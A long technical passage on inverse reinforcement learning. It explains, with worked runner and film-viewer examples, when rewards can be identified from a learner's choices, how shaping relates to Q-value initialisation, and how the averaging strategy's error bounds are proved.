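The observer can assume more about the reward instead of collecting more kinds of data. A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Running and resting would then earn the same reward today, and the runner's choice would reflect only the value of being fit tomorrow. A run has the same effect on tomorrow's fitness whether they are fit or unfit now, so they would have to run equally often in both states. They don't, so no state-only reward fits their behaviour. If they ran on 80% of mornings in both states, a state-only reward would fit, and it would be unique up to a constant, with a fit day worth 1.39 more than an unfit one.

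Even when a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that in a deterministic environment, it is unique only if any two states can be connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from the same earlier state. The pilot example again fails this condition, because Paris and Rome never follow from the same city. Rolland and colleagues notice that the general condition for a unique state-only reward is also the condition for identifying an unrestricted reward from two discount factors in one environment.

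Another option is to assume that the reward of one action is already known in every state. Sinong Geng and colleagues, who built a method on this idea in 2020, call it an anchor action. If resting always earns 0, the reward formula gives

0 = (1/β) log π(rest | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, rest) v(s′)

for each state s. There are as many equations as unknowns, and since γ is less than 1 they always have exactly one solution. For the runner, v is 1.151 when fit and 0.693 when unfit, which makes a run worth 0.46 when fit and −0.23 when unfit. Even the constant is fixed.

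The observer should be wary of this precision. The data can contradict the assumption of a state-only reward, as they do for the runner, but never the assumption of an anchor action, because the equations have a solution for any softmax policy. If the runner has the fitness reward, resting earns 1.195 when fit and −0.347 when unfit. Assuming that resting earns 0 would then be wrong, but the record of runs and rests would not reveal the mistake.

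A less drastic assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. For the firm with fluctuating productivity, Rolland and colleagues used sales, existing capital and new investment as these quantities. Observing two experts was then enough to determine all three weights exactly, although no number of experts could have determined an unrestricted reward.

### Watching the whole learning process

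For one standard kind of learner, even a complete record of its learning, including every policy it passes through before it settles, does not remove the ambiguity unless the observer knows what the learner expected at the start.

In *Q-learning*, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the change

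Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)),

where α is the learning rate and the expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a proof that dates from 2003, compares two such learners. One receives the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other receives the plain reward r, but its starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

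Suppose the two have had the same experiences so far, and the second learner's estimates are still higher by Φ(s). Its next error is

r + γ max_b (Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)),

where Q stands for the first learner's estimates. Moving the Φ terms next to r turns this into the first learner's error with the shaped reward. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap of Φ(s) remains. It remains after every later step too.

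Adding Φ(s) to every estimate in a state does not affect a softmax choice, so the two learners choose each action with the same probability.

For example, two runners each start fit and go for a run, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and β = 2. One has the fitness reward and starts with every estimate at 0, while the other has the enjoyment reward and starts pessimistic about being fit.

| | Fitness reward | Enjoyment reward |
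|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates when fit | 0 | −2 |
| Starting estimates when unfit | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the run | 0.888 | −0.112 |
| Discounted value of being fit tomorrow | 0 | −1 |
| Error | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| New estimate for running when fit | 0.444 | −1.556 |
| Estimate for resting when fit | 0 | −2 |
| Chance of running next morning | 71% | 71% |

The first runner is pleased by how good it feels to be fit, and the second finds being fit less bad than they feared. They behave the same way that morning and every morning after.

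*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the result compares learners that have seen the same sequence of samples. The objection is fair for an engineer choosing between shaping and better starting values, since two separate training runs will see different samples. But it doesn't help the observer, because the two learners have the same choice probabilities after any given history and the environment responds to them in the same way. Every possible record is therefore equally likely under either explanation.

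Wiewiora's argument also covers several related learning rules, including Sarsa, which uses the action the learner takes next instead of the best one. It also holds for a learner that uses soft action values, because raising every estimate in a state by the same amount raises that state's soft value by that amount. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the matching result for the end of learning, where shaping lowers the final soft action values by exactly Φ(s). The formula that Jacq and colleagues use to infer a reward from two successive policies also leaves a shaping term undetermined.

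If the observer does know the starting values, the record of learning becomes much more useful. A runner with the enjoyment reward whose estimates all start at 0 would have a 47% chance of running on the second morning, not 71%. The observer may be able to look up a software agent's starting values, but a person's initial expectations are much harder to find out and can have a large effect. Wiewiora notes that when a learner has to find a goal, low starting values can make the search exponentially long, while high ones keep it manageable in a deterministic environment. A slow start may therefore come from low starting values rather than from the reward.

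### When the ambiguity matters

While the environment stays the same, all the remaining rewards predict the same settled behaviour, so the ambiguity is harmless. The trouble starts when the environment changes. Suppose the inferred reward differs from the true one by w(s) − γ Σ T_old(s′ | s, a) w(s′), a shaping term that uses the old transition probabilities. In the new environment, harmless shaping would have to use the new ones. The mismatch acts as a spurious extra reward of

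γ Σ_s′ (T_new(s′ | s, a) − T_old(s′ | s, a)) w(s′).

This explains why the two rewards gave different predictions for the runner on the fitness drug. If the true reward is the enjoyment reward but the observer infers the fitness reward, w is 2 for fit and 0 for unfit. On the drug, resting leads to being fit, so it gains a spurious reward of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which lowers the prediction from 80% to 35%.

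*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward will work with a different discount factor, even one very close to the original. For example, the runner's original behaviour also fits a reward in which being fit is worth 200 more than being unfit and running is correspondingly unpleasant. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.51, this reward predicts running on more than 98% of mornings in both states, while the enjoyment reward still predicts 80% and 50%.

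Such extreme rewards are often implausible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the possible rewards lie within known bounds, which rules out the extremes, a reward inferred from one expert works approximately in environments similar enough to the original. To be sure it works exactly across a wide range of environments, the observer has to know the reward up to a constant.

Predicting optimal behaviour in a particular new environment does not always require identifying the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from two experts is safe to use in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards. In a grid with random wind, which the agent cannot control, they never identified the full reward. But after observing four experts under different wind patterns, they could predict optimal behaviour under new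 ones.

By the same reasoning, an observer who doesn't know how much the runner likes sunshine can still predict their running in a wetter year, but not whether they would move somewhere sunnier. Villin and colleagues split the error in their guarantee for new environments into two parts. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations from the old environments do not reduce it.

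## How the learner is modelled and how an inference is scored

To prove anything about a learner that is still improving, we need to assume something about how it chooses and how quickly it stops making mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study two alternative assumptions, that the learner's choices converge to a softmax policy or that its regret becomes negligible. They also propose three ways to score the observer's guesses.

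### The softmax learner

With one state, the learner begins round t with an estimate R̂_t(a) of the reward of each action. It chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β R̂_t(a)), with the same β in every round. The estimates have to improve fast enough that

Σ_{t=1}^{T} max_a |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T),

where f(T), the *learning-error bound*, grows no faster than T^α for some α between 0 and 1. The total error may grow without limit, but the average error per round tends to zero.

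If the film viewer's largest error on evening t is 1/√t, the errors add up to about 18.6 after 100 evenings and 198.5 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.19 to 0.02. In this case, f(T) = 2√T is a valid bound on the total error.

Because the bound applies to the total, the error does not have to shrink every round. A viewer who is wrong by 1 on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and right on all the others, has a total error of at most √T. This viewer's errors become rarer but never stop. The bound also rules out some harmless errors. A viewer who always overrates every genre by 0.1 makes perfect softmax choices, yet adds 0.1 to the total every evening. Comparing only the gaps between rewards would fix this.

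The model does not specify where the estimates come from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the learner see the exact reward of each action it takes, so in the film example, trying each genre once would be enough to learn all the rewards. They leave open whether their results hold for noisy rewards, such as enjoyment that varies from one thriller to the next.

With several states, the learner has estimates Q̂_t(s, a) of the action values, and the bound applies to each state separately. The errors on the N_T(s) visits to state s must add up to at most f(N_T(s)). A runner who has been unfit on only three mornings may therefore still have a poor idea of what to do when unfit. The target Q* assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, so the limit is the Boltzmann-rational policy, not the entropy-regularised one. There is no discounting, because the whole record is one finite episode.

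### The no-regret learner

The rival model makes no mention of softmax choices or estimates. It requires only that

T max_a R*(a) − Σ_{t=1}^{T} R*(a_t) ≤ f(T),

where a_t is the action in round t and f(T) again grows more slowly than T. A viewer who happens to pick a thriller on the first evening and never watches anything else qualifies, with a regret of zero.

With several states, regret compares the learner with the best policy followed from the start of the episode. A runner who always rests is therefore compared with someone who has been running, and enjoying the benefits, all along. If each morning were judged separately, with the runner's poor fitness taken as given, they may seem to lose little by resting.

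If β is fixed, no learner can satisfy both models unless all actions are equally good. The viewer with β = 2 keeps losing about 0.21 per evening, or 212 per 1,000 evenings, even with perfect knowledge of their tastes. At β = 10 the loss falls to about 3.4 per 1,000 evenings, but the total still grows in proportion to time.

A softmax learner can have vanishing average regret only if β rises. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that with two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, β must grow at least about as fast as (log t)/Δ, even if the learner knows both rewards. Otherwise the regret grows faster than (log T)/Δ, the order that good algorithms achieve.

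Raising β too quickly is also a mistake. In one example from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the first action always pays 0.5, while the second pays 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. A learner who gets only zeros from its first few tries of the second action will estimate that action's reward at 0. If β has been above 2 log t from the beginning, there is a fixed chance that the learner never tries the second action again, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do find a schedule that works, which keeps β at 1 for an initial period and then raises it logarithmically, but the learner must know the gap and T in advance to use it.

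### Algorithms for one state

Whether a real algorithm fits the softmax model depends on its details.

The simplest candidate is a viewer who averages their past enjoyment of each genre and chooses by softmax over those averages. If β = 2 and the averages stay between 0 and 1, the viewer picks each genre with probability at least 1/(1 + 2e²) ≈ 0.063, or about one evening in sixteen. The errors in all three averages therefore keep shrinking, roughly as 1/√t, so f(T) is of order √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. At β = 10, the same lower bound is only about one evening in 44,000. The viewer still fits the model eventually, but this may take longer than a lifetime.

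A small change to the algorithm can mean that the viewer no longer fits the model. Suppose the viewer instead moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards their latest experience of that genre. If enjoyment varies from film to film, the most recent films keep shifting the estimates, and the average error levels off above zero. The total error then grows in proportion to T.

*Policy gradient* algorithms store a score θ(a) for each action rather than an explicit reward estimate. They choose actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(a)) and adjust the scores in the direction that most improves the objective. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies this method with the entropy bonus of 1/β per unit of entropy. We can read θ(a)/β as the learner's implied estimate of the reward. Ignoring a constant added to every estimate,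 the distance between these estimates and R* shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, so the total error over T steps stays below a constant as T grows. The percentage can be tiny, though, because it depends on the probability of the rarest action.

Without the entropy bonus, the same algorithm converges to the best action instead of a softmax policy. Mei and colleagues show that if it starts with equal probabilities, its total regret is at most of order log T, so it is a no-regret learner.

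Even the no-regret version can mislead an observer for a long time. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from action probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the algorithm gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

*Natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales the steps, is easier to follow. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, give a one-state update that, in terms of the implied estimates, amounts to

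R̂_{t+1}(a) = (1 − k) R̂_t(a) + k R*(a),

apart from a constant, where k is between 0 and 1 and depends on the step size. Take the viewer whose early estimates were 0.2 for thrillers, 0.6 for comedies and 0.4 for documentaries, and let k = 0.25. The estimate for thrillers rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.55, while the largest error falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then 0.45. Added up over all future steps, the largest errors come to 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, so f(T) = 3.2 is enough for every T.

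With k = 1 the learner would finish in a single step, because the update uses the true reward of every action, including actions the learner has never tried. The results of Mei and colleagues also assume exact gradients, so they describe how quickly an algorithm can optimise a known objective rather than how quickly it can learn from experience. Cen and colleagues also allow for errors in the action values. If those errors have a fixed size, convergence stops at an error proportional to that size, and the learning-error bound fails.

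### Algorithms for several states

Cen and colleagues also analyse *soft policy iteration*, which calculates the soft action values of the current policy, switches to the softmax of those values, and repeats. With exact calculations, the error shrinks by a factor of γ each iteration. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that the algorithm still converges to a unique softmax policy when the discount factor varies by state but not over time. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend the exponential convergence of policy gradient to continuous states and actions. Their learner changes its policy continuously instead of in steps, and its features must be rich enough to represent the soft action values.

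All these algorithms converge to a softmax of soft action values, whereas the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues requires convergence to Q*. For the runner with the fitness reward, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, running on a fit morning beats resting by 0.693 in soft action value but by 0.811 in Q*. This difference remains however long an entropy-regularised runner learns, so their total error relative to Q* grows every morning. Such a runner would fit the model if the learning-error bound used soft action values instead of Q*.

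Q-learning comes closer to the original definition. Its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, so it estimates Q* even if the learner's choices follow a softmax policy. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) studies a Q-learner that acts at random with probability ε and otherwise makes a softmax choice at fixed β. With a constant learning rate, the mean squared error stops falling at a level roughly proportional to that rate, so the rate must shrink for the learner to satisfy the bound.

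The random choices cause a separate problem, because the mixture is not exactly softmax. If the viewer chooses at random on 10% of evenings, their settled probabilities are 0.632, 0.254 and 0.114. The log-ratio formula then gives a gap of about 0.85 between thrillers and documentaries, instead of 1.

*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a shrinking learning rate. Its general bound on the error after n steps is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, if the learning rate is proportional to 1/n and exploration does not fade. This would cover a fixed β. The paper also lets β rise as b log n. If b is small enough, the estimates still converge fast enough for a sublinear f(T). But such a learner fits neither model well, because its β is not fixed and its guaranteed regret is only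 just sublinear, with an exponent of T of 15/16 or above under the paper's conditions on b.

*Sarsa*, whose update uses the action the learner takes next, may not settle at all. On average, its update weights the next state's action values by their softmax probabilities. Raising one value also raises its weight, so the average can rise by more than the value did. For example, with β = 2 and action values of 1 and 0, the average is 0.881. If the first value rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.109. A discount factor of 0.98 reduces this to 0.107, which is still more than 0.1, so an error can grow as it passes from one state to another.

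*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a small problem in which this prevents convergence. With γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55, two sets of action values are consistent with the update, and Sarsa's estimates bounce between them indefinitely. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reports similar chattering at β = 100 and proves convergence only to a bounded region. Even when Sarsa settles, it may not reach Q*. Nanda and Chen point out that reaching Q* requires a policy that can come arbitrarily close to always choosing the best action, which a fixed β rules out.

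Asadi and Littman's remedy is to replace the softmax average with the *mellowmax*,

(1/ω) log((1/n) Σ_a exp(ω Q(s, a))),

where n is the number of actions and ω plays a similar part to β. If no action value changes by more than 0.1, neither does the mellowmax. The soft value V(s) differs from it only by a constant, which helps to explain why soft policy iteration converges. With Asadi and Littman's version of Sarsa, the learner still makes softmax choices but recalculates β in every state. An observer who assumed a single β would get the gaps right within each state, apart from scale, but could not compare gaps between states.

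### Three ways to score a guess

The observer guesses a reward function R_t in each round, using only the choices made so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose three measures of the error, each summed over the rounds.

- The **best-action error** is the true reward lost by acting on the guess, R*(a*) − R*(â_t), where a* is the truly best action and â_t is the best action according to R_t.
- The **policy-divergence error** is the KL divergence Σ_a p_t(a) log(p_t(a)/p*(a)), where p_t and p* are the softmax policies of R_t and R*.
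- The **largest-gap error** is max_a |R_t(a) − R*(a)|.

Adding a constant to every guessed reward changes only the largest-gap error. Since choices do not reveal the constant, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true rewards and the guessed rewards each add up to the same known number, which is 1.5 in the film example.

Suppose the observer guesses rewards of 0.7 for thrillers, 0.8 for comedies and 0 for documentaries. An observer who acts on this guess chooses comedies and loses 0.5. The largest-gap error is 0.3. At β = 2, the guess implies probabilities of 0.405, 0.495 and 0.100, while the true probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The policy-divergence error is 0.158. The second guess in the table correctly identifies thrillers as the favourite.

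| | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary | Best-action error | Policy-divergence error | Largest-gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong favourite | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.3 |
| Right favourite | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.2 |

The second guess has no best-action error, but it could still lead to a bad recommendation. Under this guess, the unclassified film, with its 60% chance of being a thriller, is worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a comedy is worth 0.7. The recommender would therefore offer a comedy, although the viewer would on average prefer the unclassified film. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also caution that identifying the best action may have little practical use.

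The policy-divergence error depends heavily on β. For the first guess, it rises from 0.158 at β = 2 to about 3.1 at β = 10, because a decisive viewer would almost never choose comedies. The error can also be tiny even for a poor guess. At β = 10, guessing −0.5 for documentaries instead of 0, with the other gap correct, gives an error of about 0.00004. The largest-gap error for the same guess is 0.33, after the guessed rewards are shifted equally so that they add up to 1.5.

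The largest-gap error is the most demanding measure. If it equals d in some round, the best-action error is at most 2d and the policy-divergence error is at most β²d²/2. So a guarantee for the largest-gap error, such as the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for the softmax learner, also limits the other two.

With several states, the best-action error becomes the expected reward lost over the episode by following the guessed policies. The other two measures add up the errors in all states, weighting each state s by a factor such as √(N_{t−1}(s)/(t − 1)), the square root of the share of past rounds spent in that state. A state visited in 4% of the rounds has a weight of 0.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this is fair because the observer has little data about states the learner rarely visits. But those states may become important if the environment changes.

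### From similar policies to good actions

Under Proposition 4 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an observer whose total policy-divergence error is at most f(T) has a total best-action error of order f(T). Here f(T) limits the observer's error, not the learner's. The proposition is true for a fixed reward function, but the printed proof gives a weaker result if the same guarantee has to cover all reward functions.

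The proof considers a single guess with a policy divergence of ε = f(T)/T per round. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, no action's probability under the guess differs from its true probability by more than δ = √(ε/2). Let â be the guess's favourite among m actions. Its probability under the guess, p(â), is at least 1/m. Its true probability is at least p(â) − δ, and the truly best action has a true probability of at most p(â) + δ, since the guess gives no action a higher probability than â. The log-ratio formula turns these probabilities into a reward gap, so that if δ is less than 1/m,

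R*(a*) − R*(â) ≤ (1/β) log((1 + mδ)/(1 − mδ)).

For small δ, the right-hand side is about 2mδ/β. Multiplying by T and substituting for δ gives a total of about (m/β)√(2T f(T)). For example, if f(T) is √T, the total is of order T^(3/4), not √T.

For a fixed reward function, a different argument gives the stated order. Any guess that ranks the wrong action highest has a policy divergence of at least some positive minimum, so the bound f(T) on total divergence limits the number of rounds with such guesses. With two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the minimum is log cosh(βΔ/2), or about β²Δ²/8 when Δ is small. Each such round adds Δ to the total best-action error, which is therefore at most about 8f(T)/(β²Δ). This is of order f(T), but the constant becomes very large when Δ is small.

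We can test the two versions with a gap that shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. In this example, there are two actions, β = 2 and the gap is T^(−1/4). In every round, the observer guesses that the actions are almost equal but very slightly favours the wrong one.

| Rounds | Gap | Total policy-divergence error | Total best-action error | Limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 1,000 | 1,003 |
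| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,025 |

The ratio of best-action to policy-divergence error rises from 20 to 200, so no single constant can make the stated order hold for all rewards. The limit from the proof is almost exact. A sensible observer would do much better than the one in this example, since with 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1 the learner would choose the better action about 5,500 times. The example shows only that a small policy-divergence error does not guarantee an equally small best-action error.

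The weaker version is still useful, because √(T f(T)) grows more slowly than T whenever f(T) does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, for a softmax learner, some algorithm achieves a policy-divergence error of order β√(mT). If they are right, the best-action error would be at most of order T^(3/4) for all rewards, and its average per round would tend to zero.

### Guessing every round or once at the end

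An observer may need to guess only once, after seeing all the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues multiply the error of this guess by T to compare the two tasks. They show that an algorithm for either task can be converted into an algorithm for the other, whichever model the learner follows.

Suppose an observer guesses the reward in every round, with a total error of at most f(T) over T rounds. Choosing one of the T guesses uniformly at random gives an expected error of at most f(T)/T, which is the required standard for a final guess. If the error measure is convex, meaning that the error of an average is never more than the average of the errors, the observer can avoid the randomness by averaging the guesses. The largest-gap error is convex.

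Averaging the guesses can fail for the best-action error. Suppose a viewer's true rewards are 1 for thrillers, 0 for comedies and 1 for documentaries. One guess is 1, 0.9 and 0, and another is 0, 0.9 and 1. Each guess ranks one of the best genres first, but their average is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which puts comedies first. The observer should instead choose the action that ranked first in the most guesses. With m actions, that action ranked first in at least T/m rounds, so T times the final error is at most m f(T).

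Averaging rewards can also fail for the policy-divergence error. With two actions, this error is bounded above however extreme the guessed reward gap is, so it cannot be convex in that gap unless it is constant. Averaging the guessed *policies* works because the KL divergence is convex in the guessed action probabilities, and the observer can then calculate a reward from the averaged policy.

Conversely, an observer with a method for making final guesses can rerun it in every round. If the method's error after t rounds is at most f(t)/t, its total error over T rounds is at most Σ f(t)/t, which is no more than about f(T) log T. When f(t) = √t, the sum is below 2√T, which is twice f(T).

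## Recovering rewards from how often each action is chosen

The simplest way to infer a softmax learner's rewards is to count its choices and pretend that it had already finished learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the *averaging strategy*. In round t, the observer has seen n = t − 1 choices. The observer takes the share p_t(a) of those choices that went to each action, treats the shares as the final softmax policy, and inverts the softmax formula:

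R_t(a) = (1/β) [log p_t(a) − (1/m) Σ_b log p_t(b)] + σ/m,

where m is the number of actions and σ is the known total of the rewards, which is 1.5 for the film viewer. The observer also has to know β.

Suppose that in 100 evenings the viewer watches 62 thrillers, 27 comedies and 11 documentaries. With β = 2, the formula gives estimated rewards of 0.93, 0.51 and 0.06. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the largest error is 0.07.

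The strategy ignores the order of the choices, so early mistakes count as much as later, better-informed choices. For example, suppose the viewer whose early estimates were 0.2 for thrillers, 0.6 for comedies and 0.4 for documentaries acts on those estimates for 20 evenings and on their true tastes for the next 80. The expected shares are then 0.575, 0.290 and 0.135. Inverting these gives rewards of 0.85, 0.51 and 0.13, so the estimated gap between thrillers and documentaries is 0.72 instead of 1. After 10,000 evenings, the same 20 mistaken ones hardly matter, and the estimated gap is 0.997.

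Discarding the early part of the record helps if the learner's mistakes are concentrated there. But the learning-error bound f(T) also allows most of the mistakes to come late, in which case an observer who discarded the first half would have fewer good rounds to dilute them.

### Proposition 5

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the averaging strategy works for a softmax learner with one state. With probability at least 1 − ε, the following holds in every round up to T in which the learner has already tried each action at least once:

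max_a |R_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ (1/κ_t) [(2/β) √(2 log(2m(T − 1)/ε)/n) + f(n)/n].

Here κ_t is the smallest probability of any action under the observed shares p_t or the final policy p*. Summing this inequality over rounds gives Proposition 5.

The proof uses the learner's average policy, p̄_t, which is the mean of the choice probabilities it used in the n rounds. The observed shares differ from p̄_t because of chance, and p̄_t differs from p* because the learner's estimates were wrong.

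To limit the effect of chance, take one action a and compare each round's outcome (1 if the learner chose a, 0 if not) with the probability of a in that round. The difference is zero on average, whatever happened before. This remains true even though the learner changes its policy in response to its experience, so the running total of the differences is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. No step is larger than 1. For such a process, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

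P(|total after n rounds| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−x²/(2n)).

Dividing the total by n gives p_t(a) − p̄_t(a). There are m actions and T − 1 rounds, so we allow each pair of action and round a failure probability of ε/(m(T − 1)) and solve for x. With probability at least 1 − ε, every share is within √(2 log(2m(T − 1)/ε)/n) of its average probability.

Errors in the learner's estimates change its choice probabilities. If every estimate changes by at most a small amount d, the softmax probability of action a changes by at most about 2β p(a)(1 − p(a)) d. Since p(a)(1 − p(a)) is never more than 1/4, the change is at most βd/2. Adding up small changes gives the same bound for large ones, so softmax is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves the same constant for a family of distance measures and shows that no smaller one is possible. Many earlier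 works used a constant twice as large, which would double the learner's part of the bound. For each action, averaging over the n rounds shows that p̄_t differs from p* by at most (β/2) f(n)/n.

The last step converts errors in probabilities into errors in rewards. By the inversion formula,

R_t(a) − R*(a) = (1/β) [log(p_t(a)/p*(a)) − the average of the same logarithm over all actions].

Neither term in the brackets can exceed the largest of the logarithms, so the reward error is at most 2/β times that. By the mean value theorem, the logarithm of a ratio p/q is at most |p − q| divided by the smaller of p and q. Combining these bounds gives the inequality, and the factor 1/κ_t comes from the second. For example, an error of 0.01 changes the logarithm of a probability by 0.02 if the probability is 0.5, but by about 0.5 if it is 0.02.

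If f(T) is of order √T, both parts shrink roughly as 1/√n and the summed error is of order √(T log T). For a given learner, the observer's average error per round therefore tends to zero.

### The bound for the film viewer

The rate is good, but the constants are large. Take the film viewer after 10,000 evenings, with β = 2, f(n) = 2√n and 95% certainty. The final probability of a documentary is 0.09, so 1/κ is about 11.

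| Source of error | Bound | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| The learner's mistakes | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The two bounds add up to 0.81. An observer who ignored the record and guessed 0.5 for every genre would have an error of only 0.5. The guaranteed error falls below 0.5 after about 28,000 evenings and below 0.1 after about 800,000, or 2,200 years. Summed over the first 10,000 rounds, the bounds total about 16,000, compared with 5,000 for always guessing 0.5.

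In practice, the averaging strategy does much better than the bound guarantees. For a settled viewer, the standard error of the inferred documentary reward after 10,000 evenings is 0.012, and it is smaller for the other two genres. The bound on the effect of chance is about 50 times as large, partly because it has to hold for every genre in all 10,000 rounds at once, which takes 5.3 standard deviations instead of one. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality also allows each choice to vary as much as a step of plus or minus 1, which is 3.5 times the real variation for documentaries. A sharper version of the inequality would halve this factor, because the outcomes 0 and 1 are only 1 apart. Converting probabilities to rewards multiplies the bound by a further 2.7.

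The bound on the learner's mistakes is loose for a different reason. The proof allows every probability to move as far as one near one half could, then divides by the smallest probability, although small probabilities move less. Suppose the viewer's estimates stopped changing when each was within 0.1 of the true value. Errors of that size could raise the documentary probability from 0.090 to at most 0.129, but the Lipschitz step allows 0.190. The viewer's choices would follow the softmax policy of the estimates, so inverting the exact probabilities would return those estimates. After adjusting them to add up to 1.5, the error would be at most 0.13, but the bound allows 1.1.

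The typical size of 0.02 in the table is for a viewer who on evening t undervalues thrillers by 1/√t and overvalues documentaries by the same amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude from their bounds that, when f(T) is of order √T, the observer's error in inferring the learner's estimates outweighs the errors in the estimates themselves. For this viewer, the errors in the estimates are larger. The bounds on the two kinds of error differ only by a logarithmic factor, so which is larger depends on constants that the bounds exaggerate to different degrees.

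### Actions the learner rarely chooses

At β = 10, the viewer watches a documentary about once in 22,000 evenings, so 1/κ is at least 22,000 and the bound after 10,000 evenings would be in the hundreds. The bound probably would not apply yet, because it holds only once the learner has tried every genre.

Until then, the averaging strategy gives no sensible estimate, because the logarithm of a zero share is minus infinity. Medical statisticians have the same problem when estimating how steeply the response to a drug rises with the dose. *Logistic regression in three-point designs* (Vågerö and Sundberg, 2004) covers trials with a low, a middle and a high dose. If nobody responds to the low dose and everybody responds to the high one, the best-fitting steepness is infinite. With ten patients per dose and response rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, this happens about 12% of the time. Some statistical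 software still returns a finite number in such cases.

The observer could avoid infinite rewards by adding one or two imaginary viewings of each genre to the counts. Vågerö and Sundberg warn that a fix for drug trials that amounts to adding observations may hide how little information the real data contain. For the viewer at β = 10, the inferred documentary reward would depend mostly on how many imaginary viewings the observer added.

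A learner with many options may also take a long time to try them all, even if it likes them equally. A viewer choosing among 1,000 equally attractive genres would need about 7,500 evenings on average to try them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee ignores this initial period, so it may be of little use when there are many actions.

Rare actions cause the same problem for at least one other family of learners. Petriconi and colleagues infer reward gaps from those learners' choice probabilities, and find that small errors in a probability can become very large errors in a gap as the probability approaches 0 or 1. They exclude rounds in which the relevant probabilities fall below a chosen threshold.

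The factor 1/κ arises partly because the largest-gap error counts all actions equally. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the squared error over states and actions, weighted by how often they occur. The paper studies agents that have finished learning and considers only candidate policies that give every action a probability of at least α. Its bound grows with powers of log(1/α) rather than with 1/α, and log(1/α) is only about 10 when α is one in 22,000.

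The film example shows why the weighting helps. For a settled viewer, the variance of the logarithm of a genre's share is about (1 − p)/(np), which is large when p is small. Multiplying by p, the genre's frequency, leaves (1 − p)/n. Errors about documentaries are still large, but they carry little weight because the viewer seldom watches them. This weighting is reasonable for scoring predictions of the same viewer's future choices, but it would be a poor choice if the recommender used the inferred rewards for a catalogue of mostly documentaries.

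### Proposition 6 and several states

With several states, the observer applies the averaging strategy to each state separately, using the share of visits to state s on which the learner chose each action. The result is an estimate Q_t(s, a) of the action values. Proposition 6 bounds the error in state s after multiplying it by the weight √(N/n), where N is the number of earlier visits to s and n is again the number of earlier rounds. If there are S states, each state's weighted error is at most

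(1/κ_t(s)) [(2/β) √(2 log(2Sm(T − 1)/ε)/n) + f(N)/√(nN)],

with κ_t(s) the smallest action probability in that state.

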